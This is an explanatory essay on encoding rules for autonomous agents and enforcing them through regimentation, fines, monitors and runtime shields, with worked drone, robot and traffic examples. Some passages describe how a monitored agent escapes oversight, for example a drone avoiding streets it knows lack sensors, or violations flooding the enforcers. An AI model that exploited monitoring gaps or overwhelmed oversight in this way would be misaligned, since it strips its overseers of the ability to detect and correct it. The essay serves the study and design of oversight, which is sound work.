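Each rule looks sensible, but together they contain a trap, and the third stage of the process exists to find it. Suppose a man falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off 30 seconds later. The alarm rule requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall. The fall rule prohibits any call until four minutes have passed. No robot could obey both. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in the rule and three in their discussion of it, but the rules conflict in this case either way.)

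An automated tool can find conflicts like this by translating the rules into a formal model of events and clock ticks, then searching for a situation in which two rules cannot both be obeyed. It also finds redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying another. For example, a duty to report an incident within an hour is redundant if there is already a duty to report it within ten minutes. Redundancy can confuse a later editor, who may relax one rule without noticing that the other still applies.

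Comparing rules in pairs can still miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose a drone must land on pad A or pad B, must not land on pad A, and must not land on pad B. The drone can obey any two of these rules, but not all three. A second method in the survey translates the whole rule set into logic and checks it at once. It can also find rule sets that fail to prevent a stated harm, or that block a task the agent is meant to do.

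For ALMI, this second method revealed a worse problem than the one with the smoke alarm. The fall rule prohibited the robot from calling for help without the person's assent, so it could not call for people who were unconscious, who needed help most.

Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults. They shorten the ban to one minute, so that the robot always has time to respond to a smoke alarm, and they apply it only if the person is responsive. The second change means the robot must also detect whether the person is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

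The tools can detect a conflict between rules but can't determine how to resolve it. The team shortened the ban from four minutes to one, which also weakens the protection for a person who has refused help in a home with no smoke. They could instead have kept the full ban and let a smoke alarm override it. Both changes remove the conflict, and the choice between them depends on how much weight a refusal should carry.

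The two remaining stages build the rules into the agent and verify that it complies. In one ALMI design, the engineers let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The verification tool produced a trace in which five one-minute clock ticks passed between the fall and the call. If any stage fails and the team cannot fix the problem, the process ends with no agent deployed, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

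### Asking the experts

A rule set can be free of conflicts and still fail to reflect what people want, so De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics, one after another, about their robot's rules. They asked whether each rule was correct and effective, whether it matched the ethical principles attached to it, and whether any rules were missing.

The interviews changed the rules. One expert helped add a rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of tiredness during an exercise, unless they have said they prefer silence. The rule for the start of a session gained an exception for patients who want privacy when the room is too warm. By the last interview, only minor suggestions remained.

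The experts also disagreed about the reason for a rule. One rule was that the robot must not share a patient's data without consent. Two experts thought this protected the patient's autonomy, while a third thought it simply reflected a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues agreed with the third. The robot does the same thing either way, but the reason would matter if the law changed.

This is fairly weak evidence that the rules are right. The researchers chose the four experts by convenience sampling, and all four worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC rules. They were well placed to notice a badly built rule, but a patient or a physiotherapist might have asked sooner about the sore knee. For ALMI, by contrast, the developers worked out the robot's tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

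### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

These difficulties can also arise with laws that contain a number, not only with soft subjects such as encouragement and consent. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in 2013 with speed limits.

Four academics took speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius over an hour-long commute and compiled a second dataset of the speed limits. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog, 52 programmers each independently wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica (2013), in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*, reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks.

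Three groups of programmers received different instructions. At one extreme, a group had to implement the letter of the law. At the other, a group received a briefing and a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

For the same drive, the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), puts the upper end at more than 500 tickets for a one-hour trip, on a route with at most two police cars on a given day. The range covers all 52 programs, so it does not show how much the written specification narrowed the differences.

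Programs that enforce the same speed limit can give different results without anyone having made a mistake. In a hypothetical example, the limit is 55 miles per hour and a sensor reads the car's speed once per second. The car does 57 for 40 seconds, 55 for two seconds, and then 58 for 20 seconds. A program that treats every reading above the limit as an offence issues 60 tickets. One that treats each unbroken run of speeding as one offence issues two, and one that allows a tolerance of five miles per hour, as many police officers would, issues none. All three compare the numbers correctly. Their results differ because the speed limit doesn't specify what counts as one violation, since a police officer with a speed gun never needed to know.

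Lack of legal training may explain some of the spread in the experiment, but probably not all of it. In *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, Escher describes preliminary results from a study in which experts in law and in computer science turned a statute into a tool for giving advice. They too varied considerably in how they understood and encoded it. In *ICAIL 2021*, the blogger gauntlet173 describes an experiment in which three people encoded the same legislation. The similarity of their rules rose from 16% to 38% after cleaning, which is still far from agreement, though the experiment was small and had no standard measure of similarity.

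### Vague terms, tolerances and missing exceptions

Vague terms are the easiest of these problems to see. The rehabilitation robot has to ask about leaving the door open if the room is "too warm", which the code defines as 26 degrees Celsius or more, a number someone had to choose. The comment beside it reads "Above 26 Celsius", so the code and the comment differ at exactly 26 degrees. This matters little in a training room, but the same mistake in a limit on emissions or noise could determine whether a machine has broken the law.

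Tolerances are harder to encode because they often exist only in practice. In the Practical Ethics post, the Prius sometimes exceeded the speed limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. Drivers usually get some leniency, partly because nobody can hold a car at a precise speed.

This argument has less force when the rule applies to the agent itself. Shay and her colleagues studied machines that punish people, whereas a run-time enforcer constrains a machine. A self-driving car doesn't need the five miles per hour of leeway that police officers allow, because it can aim for 52 and stay under a limit of 55 on hills. The enforcer deals with imprecision by making the rule stricter, not laxer as a police officer does. If a programmer copied the officer's tolerance into the car's enforcer, a margin meant to forgive small errors would permit the car to speed.

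Missing exceptions matter more for an enforcer than for a ticketing system. Hartzog and colleagues point out that many crimes allow a defence of necessity, for example for a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital. That driver could explain an unfair ticket to a judge, but a later explanation would not help the patient if an enforcer had already held the car back. Hartzog and colleagues also cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a small branch sticking out into the road. A human driver would drift over the double yellow line to avoid it, but an automated car that strictly obeyed the line might stop dead and be hit from behind.

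SLEEC rules can express all of these exceptions once somebody has thought of them, but no list of exceptions is known to be complete. Calinescu and colleagues say that when a rule set is "sufficient" remains an open question.

### Can language models do the translation?

Language models can read a statute and write code, so they are obvious candidates for turning ordinary prose into structured rules. The later steps don't require them, because a compiler can already turn a SLEEC rule into executable form and formal tools can already find conflicts between rules. Language models can also help people understand what these tools find, and Calinescu and colleagues mention one tool that uses them to help debug and resolve badly formed rules.

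*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a rule language for constraining language-model agents and tests rules written in it by OpenAI's o1 model. For robots doing household tasks, about 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous (precision), and they caught about 71% of the hazards (recall). The rules also identified about 87% of risky code and kept self-driving cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios. o1 is now old, and newer models may well do better.

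These figures measure how the rules performed on test cases. That seems better than comparing the rules with a reference translation, since human translators agree so little that a score would depend heavily on whose version was the reference. But a test on cases depends on the expected answers being right. Denis Merigoux, in an abstract for COHUBICOL's *Philosophers Seminar 2021* (2021), calls this an instance of the specification problem in computer science: the machine cannot reason about the law, so the programmer has to make sure that the code captures its letter and intent. When De Sanctis and colleagues tested their code, the expected answers came from the same reading of "unless" as the code itself, so the test can show that the code matches the rule, but not that the rule is right for a patient with a sore knee.

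The most worrying error is a missing exception. If a model writes a rule that contradicts another, a conflict checker will probably detect it. If the model leaves out the exception for an unconscious patient, the rules may still be consistent, and the whole-set check will find the gap only if somebody has specified that the robot must be able to help people who cannot respond. For now, it makes sense to use a language model to draft rules and suggest awkward cases, and to have a person who knows the norm review both.

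### What to leave to people

Some legal scholars doubt that better translation would solve the problem. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, accepts that some ways of writing law as code could strengthen legal protection, but objects to treating law as only a set of rules. It argues that law must also let people interpret the rules, deliberate about them and contest what they should mean in a particular case. Hartzog and colleagues trace a similar idea to Plato, who argued that no law can set out what is best for everyone in every circumstance, because people and their actions differ too much.

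Hartzog and colleagues propose that whoever automates one part of law enforcement should deliberately keep people in the parts that follow. For example, people should review what automated surveillance flags and hear appeals against automated penalties.

The equivalent for an autonomous agent is to formalise the part of a norm that a machine can check and refer the rest to a person. A developer can code the boundary of the hospital's airspace as it stands and leave the operator to decide whether an emergency justifies landing in the schoolyard. Grimmelmann describes s(LAW), a system that handles ambiguity or official discretion in a legal text by returning one answer for each way of resolving the question. An enforcer could act when all the answers agree and ask a human when they don't.

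This is a good answer to the claim that nothing legal can be automated, and it is probably the best arrangement available for many rules. But it relies on the person paying attention, and Hartzog and colleagues cite studies in which people followed an automated decision even when they suspected the system was malfunctioning. It also requires time to ask, which a car approaching a branch in the road does not have.

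Deciding which cases to refer is harder. A system like s(LAW) can flag an ambiguity that its programmers noticed and wrote down. Nobody had marked the sore knee as a doubtful case, so rule S2 gives one definite answer, and nothing prompts the robot to consult anyone before it shows the next exercise.

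## Should a violation be made impossible, or possible at a price?

Once a machine can check a norm, someone has to decide whether to make violations impossible (regimentation) or to let them happen and penalise them (sanctions). Both ideas come from research on societies of software agents, where programs with different owners trade, negotiate or share a road.

*Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems* (Dell'Anna, 2021) gives the example of a city that wants to keep cars off a road. The city can close the road, or it can fine every driver who uses it. Closing the road also stops a driver who is rushing someone to hospital. A fine lets that driver through, but it also fails to deter people rich enough not to mind paying.

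### Electronic institutions and sanction-based systems

An electronic institution is a software platform through which agents must conduct all their dealings. If an auction on the platform closes at noon, an agent that bids at 12:01 gets an error message. The agent cannot break the rule, because nothing counts as a bid until the platform accepts it. Regimentation is easy here because the platform creates the actions it regulates. Nobody has that power over a drone, which can enter a hospital's airspace without anyone's approval.

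In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues cite electronic institutions as an example of regimentation and object that regimentation drastically curtails the agents' autonomy. They also consider it less flexible, because only agents built to the right specification can join.

They prefer a system based on sanctions. It can admit agents whose inner workings nobody else knows, because it only has to watch what they do and impose a loss on those that violate a norm. An agent may then break a norm when that is in its interest. This can even be good for the system as a whole, as when a car crosses a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry and keeps the traffic moving.

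An agent can also regiment itself. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a rescue robot that searches buildings with a different team each time, so its developers cannot build in every team's rules. One team might require each robot to tell the others that it has searched a room before it moves to the next. If the robot accepts this norm, a layer on top of its ordinary decision-making blocks the move until the message has been sent, and triggers the message if the robot had not planned to send it. The method assumes that the robot has already decided to comply, and doesn't cover how to choose which norm to break when the robot cannot obey them all.

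### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an agent would gain 40 from a violation, and the monitor has a 0.25 chance of detecting it. In the simplest model of deterrence, the agent compares the gain *g* with the fine *F* multiplied by the detection chance *p*. It complies if

$$pF > g, \quad\text{that is,}\quad F > \frac{g}{p} = \frac{40}{0.25} = 160$$

A fine of 150 costs the agent 37.5 on average, so the violation still brings an average net gain of 2.5. A fine of 170 costs it 42.5 on average, which makes the violation unprofitable. If the authorities also take back the gain of 40 whenever they catch the agent, any fine above 120 is enough.

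The required fine rises quickly as detection gets worse.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to outweigh a gain of 40 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 40 |
| 0.5 | Above 80 |
| 0.25 | Above 160 |
| 0.05 | Above 800 |
| 0.01 | Above 4,000 |

Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence, because an agent gains less from complying if it may have to pay anyway. If the monitor fines compliant agents with probability *q*, the condition becomes

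$$(p - q)F > g$$

If *q* is 0.05, the fine has to exceed 200 instead of 160, and each compliant agent loses at least 10 on average in wrongful fines. If the monitor fined compliant agents as often as violators, no fine would deter anyone.

### Agents that a fine does not deter

All of this assumes that the fine affects the agent's choices. A drone's route planner will choose the same path whether the fine is 160 or 16,000, unless the fine is among the costs it minimises. The operator usually pays the fine and may respond by changing the software. That can work well, but it takes days or weeks, during which the drone keeps violating the norm. The operator may also decide that the fines are a reasonable cost of doing business.

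An operator with little money is hard to deter too. If a company has only 100 left, it can lose at most 100, whatever the fine. At a detection chance of 0.25 it expects to lose 25, which is less than the 40 it gains from the violation. A larger fine would not deter it, but a detection chance above 0.4 would.

Fines also fail when money cannot make up for the harm. A payment can more or less compensate for some noise over a schoolyard, but not for a heron colony that has abandoned its nests or a collision with a rescue helicopter. A fine that prevents 99 violations in 100 would be a great success against noise, but could still allow a disastrous helicopter collision. Where a single violation is intolerable, regimentation is the better choice, provided that the enforcer can stop the action.

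### How a monitor finds out

Sanctions have one practical advantage over regimentation: an enforcer has to judge an action before blocking it, but can impose a fine a week later. The evidence has to be good, though, and some of the agents involved may have reasons to falsify it.

Modgil and colleagues give the example of a company that orders goods. Once the supplier reports that the goods are in stock, the company has seven days either to cancel the order or to accept it and pay, unless the supplier goes bankrupt. A monitor can represent this norm as a small network of states. The stock notice moves the norm from "not in force" to "in force". If the company cancels, or accepts and then pays, the norm moves to "fulfilled". If the company does neither within seven days, the norm moves to "violated". The norm ends if the supplier goes bankrupt.

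Establishing that the company has paid is difficult. If the monitor accepts a message from the company's finance department as proof, the department can send one without paying and escape the sanction. If the monitor relies on the supplier instead, the supplier can keep the money and deny receiving it, so that the company pays a penalty as well. Modgil and colleagues therefore require the parties to agree in advance on what counts as payment and whom they trust to observe it. Here that might be the bank. They also want the monitor to explain each violation, so that any mitigating circumstances are known before anyone imposes a sanction.

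Even an honest monitor can miss violations. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms*, call a monitor partial if it cannot tell certain traces apart. Suppose drones must stay at least 30 metres above a schoolyard, and a ground sensor reports their height only in bands of 20 metres. A drone at 25 metres and one at 35 metres give the same reading, though only the lower one violates the norm. The town could buy a better sensor, or it could change the minimum to 20 or 40 metres, either of which the current sensor can check perfectly. Lowering it to 20 would let drones fly closer to the children, while raising it to 40 would forbid harmless flights at 35.

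A town with many sensors also has to decide where to combine their evidence. A central monitor is a single point of failure and an attractive target for attackers. Dastani and colleagues describe decentralised designs in which several monitors each observe part of the system and share information. Sharing takes time, so these monitors detect some violations late. The delay is usually acceptable if the violation is punished with a fine, but it makes detection useless for blocking the violation.

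Monitors may also have their own interests. If delivery companies have to report each other's violations, reporting uses up some of the reporter's resources, and a company may prefer to accuse a rival or protect a partner. Even when reports are accurate, the agent that broke the norm may not be at fault, for example if another drone forced it down.

Dastani and colleagues quote earlier researchers who think that complete monitoring may be infeasible in very large systems and that designers may have to settle for a known probability of detection. The lower that probability, the larger the fine would have to be, as in the table above. But an average probability can be misleading. If sensors cover a quarter of the streets and the drone knows which ones, it has no chance of being caught on the others, and no fine will deter it there. Moving the sensors around at random would help more than a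 larger fine.

A more basic problem is that most software architectures for norm-governed agents treat the monitor as an abstract facility, and their designers seldom build one. Dastani and colleagues made this criticism in 2018, and it is a good reason for caution about results that assume violations will be detected.

### Changing the sanctions during operation

A norm can fail to achieve its purpose even if every agent obeys it. A speed limit chosen for dry weather may be wrong in snow. Dell'Anna also notes that a new regulation on carbon dioxide emissions could make older traffic rules inadequate. He, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz developed a way to revise norms while the system runs.

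Their supervisor records which agents obey each norm and whether the system is meeting its objectives. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates how likely one thing is given another. The network might show, for instance, that queues are less likely when cars obey the speed limit. If the system falls short of its objectives, the supervisor uses the network to decide which violations should become more or less common. It then chooses new sanctions, partly based on an estimate of what the agents are willing to pay, and repeats the process.

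The supervisor can lower the sanction for breaking a norm if the objectives are more likely to be met when agents break it.

Dell'Anna tested the method on a simulated two-lane ring road. The city's objectives were short trips and few halted cars, and its norms were a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. Each norm carried a sanction of 0, 1, 2 or 3. The supervisor chose the sanctions separately for two traffic situations, one with 40 cars and an obstacle and the other with 80 cars and no obstacle. This gave 16 combinations of sanctions for each situation, and 16 × 16 = 256 possible settings in all.

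The cars had four types of simulated driver. "Brave rich" drivers liked to go fast and drive close to the car in front, and would pay up to 2 to break either norm. "Brave middle-class" drivers would pay up to 1. The other two types would pay nothing.

In the hardest of the 12 experiments, three quarters of the drivers were brave and rich, the speed limit was 8 metres per second and the minimum distance was 2 metres. Raising the sanction for a norm from 1 to 2 only reduced the share of drivers with a reason to break it from about 84% to 75%, but raising it to 3 reduced the share to zero. Fines may therefore seem to have almost no effect until they exceed what the most determined group will pay.

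Only three of the 256 settings met the target of achieving the objectives with a probability of at least 0.8. Dell'Anna ran six revision strategies from every possible starting point. The best one estimated how far the violations of all the norms had to change together, and it needed about 12 revisions on average. The others averaged between 21 and 52. Trying settings at random without repeats would take about 64 attempts on average, so the data helped the best strategy. But from its worst starting point, it needed 162 revisions.

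These results are encouraging for traffic jams, but they depend on assumptions that would not hold in a real town. The monitor detected every violation, the supervisor had an accurate estimate of the drivers' preferences, and those preferences never changed. Each revision also means a period in which agents operate under rules that don't work yet. That is tolerable when the rules are meant to prevent congestion, but not when they are meant to prevent helicopter collisions.

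The choice of objectives matters at least as much. The supervisor in the experiment optimized for short trips and few halted cars. It ignored noise, emissions and injuries, except where they affected traffic. If cars flowed better when drivers ignored the minimum distance, the supervisor could lower the penalty for tailgating. Somebody accountable to the public should therefore limit how far a program may change a penalty. The program shouldn't be able to lower the penalty for entering the hospital's airspace to speed up parcel deliveries.

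### Too many violations at once

Each violation that a system detects also creates work, because someone or something has to check the evidence, impose the sanction and repair the damage. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) lists "norm denial of service" as a threat to this process. In such a case, an agent keeps committing violations faster than the recovery mechanism can handle them. The response to later violations may then remain incomplete or never start.

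Suppose a town's staff can process 20 drone violations an hour, and a fleet starts producing 100 detected violations an hour. The backlog grows by 80 an hour, and if the town never clears it, only one detected violation in five leads to a fine. If each violation has a 0.25 chance of being detected, the chance of being fined falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and the fine needed to offset a gain of 40 rises from 160 to 800.

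Overload is worse than an ordinary backlog because each extra violation lowers the expected penalty for the next one, so agents that used to comply may no longer have an incentive to do so. A thousand drones that all get the same faulty software update could start this process by accident, without any agent planning an attack.

The Future of Life Institute suggests that the enforcement system needs flow control to manage its own workload. The system could deal with the most harmful violations first and fine the others in bulk. It could also suspend any agent that exceeds a certain number of violations in an hour, using regimentation as a backstop for sanctions. The institute describes the threat as a research topic, not as something observed in an experiment, but a system that relies on human reviewers would be easy to overload.

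Regimentation has a similar problem when an enforcement point receives more proposals than it can check. It must either hold them, which stops the fleet from acting, or let them through unchecked, which gives up the guarantee that violations are impossible.

### The case against perfect enforcement

Legal scholars have debated a similar question about people. Much of that debate goes back to Jonathan Zittrain's 2008 book *The Future of the Internet*, which discusses "perfect enforcement". According to a casebook on H2O, a site for open legal textbooks, this means that designers of digital systems can often build a rule into the architecture so that it enforces itself, which is enormously useful in some cases but may be too heavy a touch.

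A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) gives two offline examples. New York City once ended a string of litter-bin thefts by bolting the bins to the pavement. The post also imagines the US authorities trying to stamp out drinking by adding disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, to the water supply of Chicago or Los Angeles. Both measures are regimentation, but hardly anyone would object to bolting down the bins, so regimentation isn't always wrong. The problem with drugging the water has more to do with how much else it affects and whether the rule should be obeyed so completely.

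Critics of perfect enforcement rely on three features of ordinary law, one of which is discretion. Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming, without saying so, that officials would be lenient, and that inefficient human enforcement protects people from the full force of those laws. The experiment in which programmers turned a speed limit into hundreds of tickets for one drive shows how harsh a familiar law can be without that protection.

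The law also recognises necessity as a defence, which a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital can raise. An enforcer that holds the car to the speed limit prevents speeding even in cases a court would excuse.

The third is the chance to contest a rule. People sometimes break a law they consider unjust so that a court will have to rule on it. If nobody can break the law, such cases never arise. Guenther, in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, discusses how a democratic constitutional state might be affected if technology could control behaviour so well that nobody broke the law.

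*Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, casts doubt on the hope that perfect enforcement would improve the law. The hope is that if a foolish speed limit were enforced against every driver, voters would soon demand a better one. The essay considers a fictional technology called the Watcher, which immediately reports the perpetrator of almost every crime. One reason for doubt is that the people burdened by a bad rule may have little influence over it.

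The objection from contestability is weaker for machines than for people. A drone has no conscience, and its operator can challenge an airspace boundary in court without flying through it. The operator does need evidence that the boundary causes harm, and an enforcer can supply some by recording every flight it blocked and how long each detour took. Discretion and necessity are harder to replace because both protect the people the drone serves.

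### The case for agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite worry. People use computers to commit crimes, so AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal acts, even when the person in charge asks for them.

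Ordinary deterrence works poorly on autonomous agents. The threat of prison can deter a person from fraud, but a program takes punishment into account only if its developers have trained or instructed it to. If punishment can't deter an agent, its design has to make it comply.

The argument is strongest for governments. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before a government entrusts agents with its power, someone should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders. A ruler who replaced them with obedient software would remove that check, so leniency towards such an agent would protect the ruler rather than the public.

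Refusal also restricts people less than critics of perfect enforcement might fear. If an agent declines to help with an illegal act, the person can still do it without the agent and answer for it in court. That freedom shrinks as people depend more on agents for things they cannot do themselves.

The author says in the LessWrong comments on an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, that the proposal concerns compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules" rather than with every law. A commenter replies that an agent which does what people want would follow any obviously good law anyway, so the law adds little. That would be convincing if developers could reliably build such an agent and people wanted the same things. But people disagree, which is partly why laws are useful, and an agent that serves only its user's wishes has no reason to respect anyone else's.

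Another open question is what it means for an agent to have legal duties. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies the proposal's central innovation as "legal actorship" without legal personhood, meaning that an agent would have legal duties but not the full rights of a legal person. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, but LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) do not claim that they reached a consensus. O'Keefe and colleagues call their own article only a first step.

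### A defibrillator on the wrong side of a hospital

Suppose a man collapses in cardiac arrest in a park, and the nearest available defibrillator is on a drone. A hospital's restricted airspace lies between them. Flying straight across takes two minutes, and the legal detour takes five. His chance of survival falls with every minute without a shock. The restriction protects rescue helicopters that land on the hospital's roof.

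A drone under strict regimentation takes the detour even if there is no helicopter within 50 kilometres. The critics have this case in mind, because a court might have excused the crossing, but regimentation prevents it before anyone can consider the circumstances.

Under a fine, the drone can still cross. If the fine is 160 and the chance of detection is 0.25, crossing costs 40 on average, and the authorities can waive the fine once they hear the reason. But a courier will also cross if a customer pays 50 extra for a faster lunch. A fine of 400 would stop the courier, but it might also stop a small charity that flies defibrillators and isn't sure of getting a waiver. And if a helicopter is landing, a fine imposed afterwards can't undo a collision.

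A law-following drone has to refuse the crossing if it is illegal, but its legality may be unclear. If the law recognises a defence of necessity here, a drone that refuses has applied the law too strictly; otherwise, it should refuse and the man has to wait. Somebody must therefore decide whether the drone may rely on necessity, and how sure it must be of the facts, before it can apply a rule to refuse illegal acts. It would need to confirm that the patient exists, that no other defibrillator is closer and that no helicopter is coming. It also has to allow for people who invent a patient to get a short cut.

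| Design | Real patient, empty airspace | Real patient, helicopter landing | Courier who invents a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict block | Loses three minutes | Avoids the helicopter | Takes the detour |
| Fine afterwards | Crosses if speed is worth more than the expected fine | May cross into danger | Crosses if the customer pays enough |
| Drone judges necessity itself | Crosses if it believes the call | Stays out only if it knows about the helicopter | Crosses if the lie is convincing |
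| Block that a controller can lift | Crosses after a short delay | Stays out | Crosses only if the controller believes the lie |

The block that a controller can lift is probably the best of these designs. The drone sends its route and its reason to the person who directs the helicopters, and that person can permit a single crossing. If the answer takes 20 seconds, the patient still gets the defibrillator two minutes and 40 seconds sooner than if the drone took the detour. The permission lifts the prohibition, so a law-following drone can accept it without breaking any rule. A human exercises the discretion that the critics want to preserve, and a court or regulator can use the record to review the decision later. Machines in public use have overrides of this kind, with mixed results.

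The arrangement works only if the controller answers. Ten couriers who falsely claimed medical emergencies at lunchtime could overload one person as easily as they could overload a fines office, so false claims would need a heavy sanction. The operator also has to decide in advance what the drone does if no answer comes. If the drone cannot reliably detect helicopters, it should take the detour, because a collision could kill everyone on board the helicopter and still leave the patient without a defibrillator. The case for crossing without an answer would be much stronger if every helicopter broadcast its position and the drone could receive the signal.

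## How is a moving or learning machine kept inside its limits?

A block on the hospital's airspace works only if the drone can stop before it gets there. The enforcer therefore has to act while the drone is still at least its stopping distance from the boundary.

Suppose the drone flies straight at the boundary at 15 metres per second. It can brake at 3 m/s², which means losing 3 m/s of speed each second, and half a second passes between the enforcer's decision and the first braking. For speed *v*, delay *t* and braking *a*, the drone needs

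$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 3} = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 \text{ metres}$$

so it must begin to stop 45 metres before the boundary. Flying slower helps a great deal, because the formula squares the speed. At 7.5 m/s the drone needs only about 13 metres.

This calculation depends on accurate figures for braking and position. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 2 m/s², the drone needs almost 64 metres to stop. An enforcer that still starts braking at 45 metres will let it cross the boundary at nearly 9 m/s. The designer could assume weak braking every day, but on calm days the drone would then brake about 19 metres too early. Any position error adds directly to the distance, so if the sensor may be wrong by 5 metres, braking must start at 50 metres instead of 45.

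### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a way to use a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify. Engineers leave the complex controller in charge and add a backup that does very little but can be verified thoroughly. They also add a switch that reads the sensors on every cycle and selects which controller commands the motors.

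The switch checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if the complex controller ran for one more cycle. If not, the backup takes over at once. On the drone, the complex controller might be a learned route planner, and the backup might only brake and hover. With a cycle of a tenth of a second, the drone covers 1.5 metres between checks. At 50 metres from the boundary, the planner can stay in charge because the drone will still have room to stop at the next check, at 48.5 metres. At 46 metres, the backup takes over because the next check would come at 44.5 metres, too close to the boundary to stop in time.

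This guarantee needs no assumption about the complex controller, so the design suits software that nobody fully understands. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* credits Simplex with pioneering the idea that a well-verified controller can override a better-performing one. However, the guarantee does depend on the backup. Hovering doesn't work as a fallback when a drone is low over the schoolyard or its battery is empty. A safe fallback is harder to find for a car, because stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than whatever the switch was meant to prevent.

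If the switch is too cautious, the backup will control the machine much of the time, and the operator will get little use from the more capable planner. A drone, for example, could be left hovering short of its destination.

### A limit on how fast the drone may approach

Simplex replaces the planner completely. A control barrier function instead adjusts the planner's commands, a little at first and more as the machine nears a limit. The designer chooses a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Every command *u* must then satisfy

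$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes under the command, and α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink each second by at most a fixed proportion of what is left. At the edge the margin is zero, so it may not shrink at all.

For the drone, a suitable margin is the distance it would have to spare if it began to stop now:

$$h = d - 7.5 - \frac{v^2}{6}$$

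The 7.5 metres cover the delay at speeds up to 15 m/s, and the last term is the braking distance. If *u* is the drone's acceleration towards the boundary, the distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the braking distance grows at the rate *vu*/3, so ḣ = −*v* − *vu*/3. With α set to 0.5 per second, the inequality becomes

$$u \;\le\; 3\left(\frac{0.5\,h}{v} - 1\right)$$

For a drone flying at 15 m/s, this gives the following limits.

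| Distance to boundary | Distance to spare (*h*) | What the inequality requires |
|---|---|---|
| 105 m | 60 m | Accelerate by no more than 3 m/s² |
| 75 m | 30 m | Do not accelerate |
| 60 m | 15 m | Brake by at least 1.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0 m | Brake by at least 3 m/s² |

On each cycle, a filter replaces the planner's command with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. If the planner commands braking at 2 m/s² when the drone is 60 metres away, the filter leaves the command alone. If the planner commands only 1 m/s² at that distance, the filter raises the braking to 1.5 m/s².

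The constant α sets the degree of caution. At 0.5, the drone must start slowing 75 metres from the boundary. At 2, it can hold its speed until it is 52.5 metres away, but it then has to brake hard with little room for error.

The guarantee depends on an accurate formula for the drone's motion, accurate readings of distance and speed, and enough braking from the rotors. If the inequality requires braking at 3 m/s² and a tailwind limits the drone to 2 m/s², no available command satisfies it. A good *h* is easy to write for a drone and a straight boundary, but much harder for a robot arm that has many joints and works with a person moving around it.

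The method's main practical advantage is speed. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* recommends barrier functions or hardware interlocks, instead of a separate layer of checks, for control loops that run in less than a millisecond.

### Shields for agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that bring the most reward. It has to try some bad actions to learn that they are bad, which is acceptable in a game but not near a hospital. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts the shield, which Bloem and others had proposed in 2015 for ordinary control systems, to keep such a machine within its rules both while it learns and afterwards. A shield is an enforcer computed from a model of the machine's surroundings.

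Their running example is a controller that learns to heat a 100-litre water tank efficiently. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the inflow valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds. When open, the valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out of the tank.

A computer builds the shield in three steps:

1. It takes two automata, one for the rules and one for the ways in which the water level can change.
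2. It combines them into a game. On each turn the surroundings pick any water level that the model allows, and then the controller opens or closes the valve. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
3. It finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could let in 6 litres and fill the tank. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank before the valve is allowed to open again.

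Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, according to the model, the surroundings could then force a violation. It therefore closely resembles the least restrictive supervisor that control engineers compute for a factory.

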